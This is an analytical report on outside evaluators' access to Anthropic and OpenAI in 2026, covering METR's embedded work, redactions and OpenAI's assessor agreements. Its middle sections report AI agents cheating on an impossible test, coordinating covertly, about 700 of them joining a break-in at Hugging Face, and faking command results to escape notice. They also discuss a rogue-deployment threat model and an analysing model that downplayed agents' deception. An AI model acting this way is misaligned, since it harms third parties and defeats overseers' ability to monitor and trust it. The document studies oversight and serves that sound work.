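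The teams also couldn't check Claude's answers against the conversations. When asked what went wrong in a conversation, Claude will name some fault even if nothing did. Anthropic's own staff deal with such problems by rewriting their questions over several weeks, but the outside teams couldn't do this because each new set of results needed another privacy review. They tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of AI conversations, but WildChat's users use AI more casually, and some questions that worked there gave misleading results for Claude's users. Anthropic removed all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that the wording had led the tool to answer incorrectly.

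Anthropic altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the open-ended categories in each study, covering 3.0% to 4.3% of the conversations. Apart from the problem with Oxford's question, it cut only descriptions of how users had bypassed its safeguards. This is reasonable for data anyone can download, but an evaluator of those safeguards would need this information and could perhaps receive it separately under a confidentiality agreement. The sample also excluded business and API customers, so it can't show how companies use Claude in their own products.

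Anthropic found the process slow and resource-intensive. It started working with the teams in February 2026 and published the data in August. It chose groups it already knew and trusted, and paid for the runs. The contracts let the teams publish inconvenient findings and gave Anthropic limited rights of review. This arrangement suits questions about society better than urgent questions about a new model, although much of the preparation would be quicker a second time.

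### How METR protects what it receives

Developers have less reason to restrict access when an evaluator can keep secrets. Under its published rules, as of February 2026, METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Only researchers working on a model's evaluation may see its outputs, and they use the codename even when talking to each other. This reduces the chance that one company's secrets will reach another through METR.

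Many of the rules concern conversation. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR warns them not to confirm that they lack access to a model, because somebody could then work out which models they can access. It also warns them not to bet on public prediction markets where they may have inside information, or put sensitive names in calendar entries that appear on meeting-room screens. METR logs slips and near misses and reviews them.

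METR's technical controls are similar to those the RUSI paper recommends. Staff log in with phishing-resistant credentials, mostly from devices that METR has approved, and can run only approved programs. Software monitors the logs for signs of stolen accounts and escalates any alert left unresolved for 12 hours. METR also gets continuing security advice from outside specialists, carries out security tests and audits at least once a year, and holds a SOC 2 Type I certification. A Type I examination assesses the design of an organisation's controls at one point in time, so it gives less assurance than an examination of how well they worked over several months.

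Smaller evaluators may struggle to pay for these security controls. If developers demanded the same controls from everyone, they would probably end up working only with the few organisations that already have them. A developer could ask less of an evaluator who uses a tightly controlled interface, since there would be less to steal from the evaluator's computers.

Secrecy also makes METR's work harder to check. If a researcher doubts a result for "playful-panda", they can't show the transcripts to a colleague outside the project unless METR gives that colleague access.

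## METR at Anthropic, with access like an employee's

According to METR's *Updates* page, a METR researcher spent three weeks in March 2026 testing the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents for weaknesses, and found several new ones. Seven months later, six METR staff had office space at the company. By then, METR had also tried a more limited arrangement with four developers at once, and evaluators had negotiated with Anthropic over who decides what they may publish.

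### The four-company pilot

From 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and raw chains of thought, as well as information about how they monitored AI in their own work and how fast their models were improving.

METR examined whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that keeps running without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means (what harm the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether the company's safeguards would stop them). METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against security and monitoring. Tests of public models alone couldn't have answered this question,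 because it depends on models that outsiders can't use and on how each company monitors them.

METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. The companies had no right to approve the public report, and a copy of METR's announcement in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* says they had "no editorial control". METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made small edits in response to their comments.

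METR acknowledged the weaknesses of these terms. A company could leave the pilot silently at any time before it approved the use of its information, so readers couldn't tell whether another company had joined and dropped out. METR mentioned redactions only when it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions, and some supporting details were removed without a note. It also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, rarely contested redactions, and left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR said its need for good relations with the companies had affected these decisions, so the companies had some influence over the report even without a right to edit it.

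### From the September pledge to the October terms

On 12 September, Dario Amodei published an essay calling on the AI industry to slow the improvement of its models, and committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match that commitment, and OpenAI later made agreements with Apollo Research and Transluce.

The pledges did not settle what the evaluators could publish. In the week of 12 October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over this because they feared leaks of trade secrets. According to a later Reuters story carried by NDTV, one person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open. Another said that the main difficulty was information both valuable as intellectual property and relevant to a model's risks. This could include a model's design. If a company built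 a model that did most of its reasoning in internal numbers instead of readable text, competitors and evaluators would both want to know how it worked, the evaluators because reading its chain of thought would no longer reveal much.

On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR the next day. It gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal tools roughly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report, adds that Anthropic encouraged its employees to share information with the six as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks.

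This access is especially useful for investigating incidents. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR proposes to read transcripts, interview employees and study the training conditions that might have encouraged the model's behaviour. Outside evaluators have to request each of these, and can only request records they know about.

Even the company may not know where all the relevant records are. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cyber evaluations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across these in August while gathering records METR had requested, and found in them a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic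 then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. Evaluators with access to internal tools can also look for missed records themselves.

The main risk to Anthropic is that its secrets leak. METR had two security incidents earlier in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's publicly accessible infrastructure. METR believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive. Giving evaluators Anthropic laptops should keep more of Anthropic's information off METR's computers. It could also let Anthropic see which files the evaluators open, which is a good reason for METR to want private interviews.

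### Anthropic's three tiers

Most evaluators will get less access than METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing.

| Tier | Scope | Information | Who approves publication | Evaluators publicly placed in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow investigations | Limited | Anthropic | SecureBio |
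| 2 | Not set out publicly | More than in tier 1 | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact | None |
| 3 | Models, safety practices and risk management | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams have | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact | METR |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, a public assessment of the dangers of the company's models. The chapter could use an outside check because, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had missed for eleven months, and revised its earlier rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

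SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights after the review. This is a sensible way to build trust with a new partner, but it gives SecureBio a reason to avoid annoying Anthropic during the review. Anthropic could remove this incentive by deciding now what SecureBio will get afterward, regardless of the review's findings.

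### What Anthropic can remove from a report

Under the October terms, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents or practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can tell readers what kind of information is missing and whether it agrees with the redaction, as long as it doesn't reveal the information itself.

News reports differ on what METR can see. CNA's first story on the announcement said Anthropic could redact information including customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture. The longer story said those three categories were off limits to METR. The difference matters because METR can judge a redaction only if it has seen what Anthropic removed. If METR can't see a model's architecture at all, it can report that limit but can't tell readers whether the missing details are important. Both accounts may be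 partly true, with METR seeing some architectural details during its work but not others.

METR also has to be willing to object publicly. In the pilot, METR set a high bar for contesting redactions because it wanted to keep good relations with the companies. It now has more to lose, since Anthropic grants the access voluntarily and could presumably decline to renew it.

### What METR has published about Anthropic

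METR's reports on Anthropic in 2026 rest on very different kinds of access. The table lists the main ones from May to early November.

| Published | Subject | What METR worked from | Anthropic's rights over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 May | Rogue deployments at four companies | Internal models, raw reasoning and company information | Could withhold its non-public facts |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | Tests before release | Could review and edit, with METR approving the final text |
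| 20 October | Misalignment section of the August risk report | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Could veto or redact anything |
| 5 November | Automated research section, and the pace of research at Anthropic | The internal report, other internal data and staff interviews | Could redact any non-public information |

The first review came out five days after Anthropic's announcement, but METR had agreed to it earlier, on older terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work "relatively lightweight" in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed some wording but none of their conclusions after hearing from the company. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi wrote that METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. Anthropic had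 raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

The section they reviewed bases its argument on eight claims. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), these include that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is both widespread and unknown. Someone who has only the internal report can judge whether the claims support the conclusion, and whether the evidence would support the claims if Anthropic described it correctly. That person can't read the underlying transcripts or find out whether the company left out an unfavorable test.

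METR had far more information in November. Anthropic had given it about 11 weeks of internal data, from mid-August to late October, and let it interview employees. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for speeding up AI research.

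Access to the internal report helped METR check the public one. Anthropic had said publicly that AI sped up its researchers by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording may have been accurate, but it conveyed more confidence than Anthropic's staff had expressed in private.

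The companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), used scores from three recent internal models that Anthropic hadn't released. No outsider could have collected these scores, even with more credits or a longer pre-release window for a public model. With them included, scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that, based on the public models alone, one could still argue that the rate of progress had hardly changed apart from a single jump.

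METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, most of which it attributed to AI. Some weaker evidence came from informal polls and interviews, in which employees who used the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. In May, METR had criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in its February risk report, partly because the sample was small and earlier METR research had found that people struggle to give calibrated answers to such questions. A twelvefold gain for each worker would also be hard to reconcile with models improving only about twice as fast, unless most of the gain went into work that did little to improve the models.

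### The missing evidence

Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR responded with a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what they were meant to hide.

The redactions affected some of the most important findings. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. If METR is right, safety researchers may have much less time to prepare than they expected. But thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so readers can't tell whether METR looked for the right ones or how close any came to being significant.

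A one-line conclusion is a poor substitute for the redacted evidence, because experts who have seen that evidence disagree about it. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to put it together. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* also mentions disagreements within METR's team.

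Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In his reply, which ETV Bharat reprinted, he said the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive. He also said that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that concerned METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision but was still weighing the pros and cons.

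The safety argument is serious, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research would mostly help people who want to do that. It justifies keeping the evidence from the public, but not limiting it to one evaluator. Anthropic could let a government institute or a second non-profit read the unredacted report and state whether it agreed with METR. That would reveal much less to competitors than publishing the evidence, and readers would no longer have to rely on one group's judgement. The commercial argument deserves less weight, particularly from a company that was preparing to sell its shares to the public that month.

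McCandlish also said that this work began well before the embedded-evaluator programme and was separate from it. Neither the October review nor the November reports therefore tested the terms announced on 15 October. The terms for the November reports let Anthropic redact anything non-public, while the October announcement promised to limit redactions to narrow categories. The categories named in news reports don't include information that might help a competitor go faster. If those lists are complete, the October terms would have required Anthropic to leave much of the November evidence unredacted. But the lists may be only examples, and METR's first report under the October terms should make this clearer.

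### Whether six people are enough

Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security firm, told Global Security Mag, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He welcomed the arrangement but expected the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal reviews, training records and incident reports while also designing its own evaluations. He thought Anthropic should add embedded evaluators as its models become more capable. John Strand, owner of Black Hills Information Security, was much more enthusiastic and hoped every frontier developer would do the same.

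Krell is clearly right about the volume. When Anthropic searched its 481 million transcripts for further break-ins, a first automated scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. METR's six staff would need about 61 years to read the flagged transcripts if each person read 100 a day, 250 days a year.

They could instead test the search. Suppose METR wrote 50 realistic transcripts of break-ins, mixed them in with the real ones and counted how many the search found. If it found 45, the true detection rate for incidents of that kind would probably be between 79% and 96%. Six people could do this in a reasonable time, and the result would help them decide how much to trust Anthropic's statement that it had found no more incidents. The test wouldn't reveal much about kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had thought to include.

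Checks like this suit a small team because the company does most of the work and the evaluators test whether it did the work well. Interviews are harder for a small team because better software does little to shorten them, and the useful ones often lead to several more.

### Who picks the evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI choose who evaluates them, and experts told Reuters that this threatens the evaluators' independence. A company could pick evaluators unlikely to embarrass it. METR's record is some evidence that Anthropic did not do this. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of the February report, one of which accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make. Even in that version, METR wrote that it didn't think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than any other evaluator.

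That is encouraging, but Anthropic still decides whom to invite next, and other evaluators who want access will notice which critics it welcomes. METR, at least, accepts no payment from the developers it assesses.

Accenture, a consulting firm, has a much closer financial relationship with Anthropic. Anthropic named Accenture its first embedded evaluator, and Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, is leading the work. The plans include model evaluations, adversarial testing and checks on whether models behave as intended. Anthropic will pay for this work directly, and Tom's Guide reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

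Anthropic and Accenture also announced a joint business group in December 2025. Anthropic describes the partnership's first product as a way for large companies to put Claude Code at the centre of their software development, with Accenture helping them redesign their work and train their staff. If Faculty found that Claude Code was hiding mistakes from its users, publishing the finding could hurt Accenture's sales.

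A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture would not meet. Financial auditing has a similar rule. Companies pay their auditors, but since 2002 US law has barred audit firms from selling many other services to the public companies they audit. An evaluator's fee is also a conflict of interest, but a contract can guarantee it whatever the evaluator finds. A joint business is harder to manage because customers may stop buying Claude Code after a bad report, whatever the contract says.

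Anthropic has acknowledged that nobody has yet settled the standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding, and is discussing pilots that non-profits would fund themselves. But strict rules on conflicts of interest would worsen the shortage of evaluators, because most consulting firms large enough to supply far more than six people probably sell AI products or advice about them. Anthropic could reduce the problem by using Accenture for routine testing and leaving the published verdict to an organisation without a stake in its sales.

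### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners permanently inside the largest banks. Krell thought the comparison worked against the company, since regulators send teams of resident examiners to big banks, rotate them, and follow a process developed over decades. Rotation matters because people who share an office with a company's staff for years may start to see problems as the staff do.

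Bank examiners also have legal powers, so a bank can't choose its examiners, withhold inconvenient records or end the arrangement when it dislikes their conclusions. METR needs Anthropic's consent to start its work, see records and continue. The accord that Anthropic and other developers signed at the White House in September is also voluntary.

METR is better placed than a US bank examiner to inform the public, because bank regulators generally keep their examination reports confidential. Depositors rely on the regulator to make the bank fix its problems. METR can't make Anthropic fix anything, so most of its influence comes from what it can publish, and heavy redactions weaken METR more than they would weaken a regulator.

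## OpenAI's outside assessors in 2026

About eleven weeks before METR moved into Anthropic's offices, it began a much shorter investigation at OpenAI into the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI agents. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report their findings and the terms of their access. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt joined them from Redwood Research under contract. In November, OpenAI made longer agreements with four organisations, including METR.

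### Six days and seven questions

On 29 July, METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions for the researchers to answer. Six were which models took part in the attack, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. The seventh, which OpenAI asked for, was whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour.

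Everything else was out of scope, including how the agents had come to behave this way in training, whether they would have done worse in other circumstances, and how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. The researchers could study only the period from 26 June to 13 July, though OpenAI has said its agents were using unauthorised message boards in training from May and went on compromising the company's own systems after 13 July. The researchers also couldn't investigate whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general alleged that the attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

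OpenAI planned for two days on site, then invited the researchers back twice because their drafts kept pointing out gaps in the records.

| Visit | Records | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts, then 200 more; the agents' full message board arrived late on the last day | A partial draft without confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so transcripts, with an explanation of how OpenAI had chosen them | A better account, and evidence that most of the relevant activity was missing |
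| 15–16 August | Nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which the researchers already had | A nearly complete record |

The transcripts had large gaps. On the second visit, the researchers drew a random sample of 100 messages from the board. Fifteen concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the researchers could trace only three of those to an agent in their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the activity. With the larger set of transcripts, the researchers traced 99 of 100 messages to an agent. Allowing for sampling error, the true share of traceable messages is probably at least 95%.

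OpenAI had picked the earlier transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. This is a reasonable way to find relevant records quickly, but it missed most of them. An evaluator who accepts a developer's selection may therefore get a misleading picture even if the developer is acting in good faith.

### What the researchers could establish

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test that requires them to break into a program through one specified flaw. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they discovered they could leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their written reasoning suggests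 that most were looking for information about the program that would score them.

Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, but few held back for that reason. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried. These findings depended on internal records and raw chains of thought, so nobody could have learned them by testing OpenAI's public models.

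On the third visit, Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had faked the recorded result of a command in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. These fakes were small and obvious tests of the technique, but the researchers couldn't rule out more skilful ones, which would be harder to spot. If the investigation had ended after two days as planned, its readers would not have known that some of the records were false.

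### What they could not test

About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI calls the "highly-persistent internal model". The outside researchers couldn't prompt it because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible precaution, since the model had just helped to break into another company, but it meant that outsiders could only read records of what the model had already done.

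Some agents, for example, noticed signs of a security breach and reasoned that they had no way to report it. To find out whether they would have reported it if they could, an evaluator would restart the model from the same point, add a reporting address to its instructions and count how often it used the address. The researchers could query GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model behind the other 5% of the agents, but its answers might not have matched the research model's.

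METR took no fee but accepted free API credits. It spent about $400,000 of them in the six days, 400 times an ordinary OpenAI research credit. OpenAI also switched off the cyber classifiers, which had been interfering with the analysis, and raised the rate limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. Without this help, three people couldn't have searched more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long.

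The researchers used the credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol analyse the transcripts, although it was one of the models under investigation. Its analyses often favoured the agent it was reading about. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent had been deceptive when it submitted malicious code under a harmless description. The researchers didn't catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had. Using a competitor's model would have revealed OpenAI's secrets to that competitor. OpenAI could have avoided both problems by running another developer's open-weight model on its own servers.

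The researchers finished the report away from OpenAI's offices and without access to the transcripts, so they could not confirm some details, such as whether one agent went through with an experiment that would probably have ruined its own task. Any agreement of this kind could easily include a day of access after the first full draft to check such details.

### OpenAI's redactions

METR had the right to describe the scope and terms of the investigation. OpenAI could remove anything else that wasn't already public. It allowed only 30 of the private report's more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, and the researchers paraphrased some of the others. It also removed some context on how the main model was trained and used, which readers would need to judge whether other models are likely to behave the same way.

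According to a statement at the top of the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. This is more useful than a list of deletions because readers can learn from it whether the conclusions still rest on evidence they can see. However, it depends on the researchers' willingness to complain. They wrote that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions.

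OpenAI published its own report on the same day. The METR team hadn't seen it, so their report can't be taken as confirmation of OpenAI's.

### The four agreements of November

A month after the METR report, Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo wanted evaluators inside the company with the same level of access as an employee. On 16 November, OpenAI announced its four agreements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They let outsiders study models during training and internal use, but each assessor works on an agreed question.

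| Assessor | Question | Main access | Length | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models covertly undermine human control, and would OpenAI notice? | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring records | Four months | Two reports, with redactions |
| METR | Did OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run produce misbehaviour that its tests missed? | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Not stated | Findings, with redactions |
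| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's own alignment tests? | Selected models, the tests, their results and safety documents | Six weeks | Findings, but no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What do a model's internals reveal during training? | Model internals and training runs | Not stated | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

"Not stated" in the table means that OpenAI's descriptions of the agreements, as Zvi quotes them, don't include that information. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at a task.

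Apollo's six people will examine four claims:

- training did not reward models for subverting control;
- demanding tests don't bring out such behaviour;
- models haven't attempted it during internal use;
- the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

The claim about internal use will probably be the hardest to check. OpenAI and Apollo agree in advance on the models and periods that Apollo can examine, and OpenAI can withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Even if Apollo finds no misbehavior in the agreed periods, a model may have misbehaved at other times. Researchers at Nightingale, Sydney Von Arx's group, think the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo could reduce this problem by choosing some of the periods at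 random. It plans to list the questions it couldn't assess.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions earlier joint work with OpenAI that stress-tested OpenAI's training methods for preventing scheming. That experience should help the Apollo team understand the records quickly. But Apollo may also have to judge methods it helped to test, so a second opinion on those methods would be useful.

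METR has more freedom than it had in the summer. It can set its own priorities and design experiments within the chosen training run, and because it can query the checkpoints, it could try something like the reporting-address test. But it can study only one run, and OpenAI acknowledges in its announcement that this is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR proposed in October. The model behind most of the July attack was a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, which is a reason to look beyond the biggest project. METR and OpenAI also plan a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but were still negotiating its scope in November.

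Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. The two organisations hope to follow this with about eight weeks of work in early 2027, when Transluce would get access to more models and learn how test results affect decisions to release them. Good tests are of little use if nobody acts on bad results, so the second stage may turn out to be more important.

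According to Zvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. He takes the refusal as a sign of Goodfire's motives.

METR still has a policy of refusing payment, and OpenAI is supplying the computing power for Apollo's and Transluce's tests. None of the four descriptions that Zvi reproduces mentions a fee. OpenAI's published protocols cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which usually stop assessors from going straight to work for a company they have assessed.

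Mother Jones reports that, in many cases, OpenAI also approves each member of the assessors' teams. A company has to screen people who will handle its secrets, but if it could reject them without giving reasons, it could also exclude a known critic.

### What employees may tell an assessor

During its six days on site, the METR team asked to speak with the researchers investigating the incident and talked with nine of them in some depth. Apollo's rules are more formal. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Follow-up questions about confidential information also go through OpenAI, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026).

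These rules make it hard for an employee to raise a concern privately. Suppose an engineer who isn't on the list knows that a monitor was switched off for two weeks during training. If she tells Apollo, OpenAI learns of the contact before she can explain it. She could ask the company to put her on the list, but that would attract attention too.

Von Arx told NPR, in a story carried by Boise State Public Radio, that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. With Slack access, an assessor could find a complaint about the monitor without knowing whom to ask. But Slack also contains plenty of personal and commercial material unrelated to safety. OpenAI could keep much of that material private by giving assessors a searchable copy of only the channels where its safety and training teams work.

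Apollo can publish what an employee said in conversation only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. In the example, Apollo could look for the two-week gap in the monitoring records. If the gap falls in a period that Apollo isn't allowed to examine, Apollo needs OpenAI's attestation.

There is a case for this rule. Employees can be wrong, particularly about other teams' work, and a published rumour is hard to correct. Apollo can also tell readers when OpenAI has declined to attest to something and how this limits its conclusions. Such a refusal would be informative. Suppose that 30% of the statements Apollo wants to use would embarrass OpenAI, and that the company refuses to confirm 80% of those but only 20% of the rest. The chance that a refused statement was embarrassing is then

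$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.2} \approx 63\%$$

Readers would have reason to be suspicious, but they wouldn't know whether a monitor had failed for two weeks or something much worse had happened.

### The October dismissals

In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Zvi writes that all three had been closely involved with the METR report, and that the stated reason was some form of inappropriate information-sharing in an outside safety collaboration.

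The dispute is partly about what an employee in that position may say. Many times a day, a technical contact has to decide whether to answer a question, mention a dataset the evaluator hasn't heard of, or explain why a record looks odd. If he answers only what is asked, the evaluator may miss the most important evidence, but if he volunteers too much, he may give away secrets that the agreement doesn't cover. A company can fairly punish a serious breach of confidentiality even when the recipient works on safety. Whether OpenAI punished the three fairly depends on what they shared and what they had permission to share.

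The three former employees see a wider retreat from outside scrutiny. Mikita Balesni, another of those who left, wrote that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer.

OpenAI's November rules at least make it clearer to staff which conversations it allows, but they may also make people more cautious. Even an approved employee who remembers the dismissals might prefer to say too little, and an assessor cannot measure what people leave out. Anthropic, by contrast, encouraged its staff to share information with METR. OpenAI could reassure its employees by promising in writing not to punish honest mistakes in conversations with assessors.

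### Does this meet Altman's pledge?

Korbak thinks it doesn't. He called the September promise "just an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". He argued that embedded auditing works only if auditors get an employee's access instead of being hired for a specific job. Von Arx made a similar point about the approved list and the lack of Slack access. Zvi was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible assessors, but noted that none of the four is checking whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate whom Zvi quotes, considered the agreements a reasonable first step.

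OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects "to deepen these relationships over time". It pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its assurance work, said the company was giving assessors deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also linked the agreements to the White House accord, under which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls.

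The agreements may well satisfy the accord, but Altman's commitment was different. The lack of an industry standard is also a weak defence, because "employee-like access" already sets a standard, and OpenAI knows what access its employees have. OpenAI could argue that many employees' access is limited too, since a researcher on one project has no automatic right to another team's data. But employees can message a colleague without telling management first, and Apollo can't do that with an unapproved employee, so on a plain reading OpenAI hasn't yet kept the pledge.

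By spring 2027, outsiders should be able to test OpenAI's promise to deepen access by checking whether Transluce's second stage has begun, whether METR's monitoring assessment is broader than the last one, and whether Apollo has had to report many refusals. UA.News reports that Apollo called its pilot an ambitious first step towards broader access and disclosure.

### OpenAI's terms beside Anthropic's

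| | OpenAI, July–August | OpenAI, November | Anthropic, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Seven questions about one incident | One agreed area for each assessor | Models, safety practices and risk management |
| Duration | Six days in three visits | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo | Began in October |
| People | Three researchers, who spoke with nine staff | Six from Apollo, with conversations limited to approved staff | Six from METR, with staff encouraged to talk to them |
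| Model access | Transcripts, but no queries to the main model | Selected models and checkpoints, with internals for Goodfire | Internal tools roughly like those of Anthropic's risk teams |
| Publication | OpenAI could redact anything non-public except the scope and terms | OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | No veto, with redactions limited to narrow categories |

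Anthropic's broader scope matters most when something unexpected turns up, like the fourth hacking incident that METR's request for records helped uncover. At OpenAI, an assessor who finds a similar lead outside the agreed area has to negotiate before following it.

The two companies' publication rules are more alike than the argument over the pledge might suggest. Both companies can remove evidence from a report, and both let the evaluator explain how the removal affects it. The main differences are the attestation rule for Apollo and the ban on Transluce publishing results about internal-only models, which other evaluators have no way to test.

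OpenAI's terms may even be better than Anthropic's for studying a particular model. They list the checkpoints, training records and monitoring data that assessors will receive, and Goodfire will work directly with model internals. Anthropic's published terms don't specify how much METR can do with a model's activations. OpenAI's arrangement could therefore work well for finding out whether one large training run produced a deceptive model. Anthropic's is better suited to finding out whether a company reports its incidents and keeps its safety commitments, because evaluators can question people who aren't on a list and look at records that nobody selected for them.

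## What the law lets regulators demand

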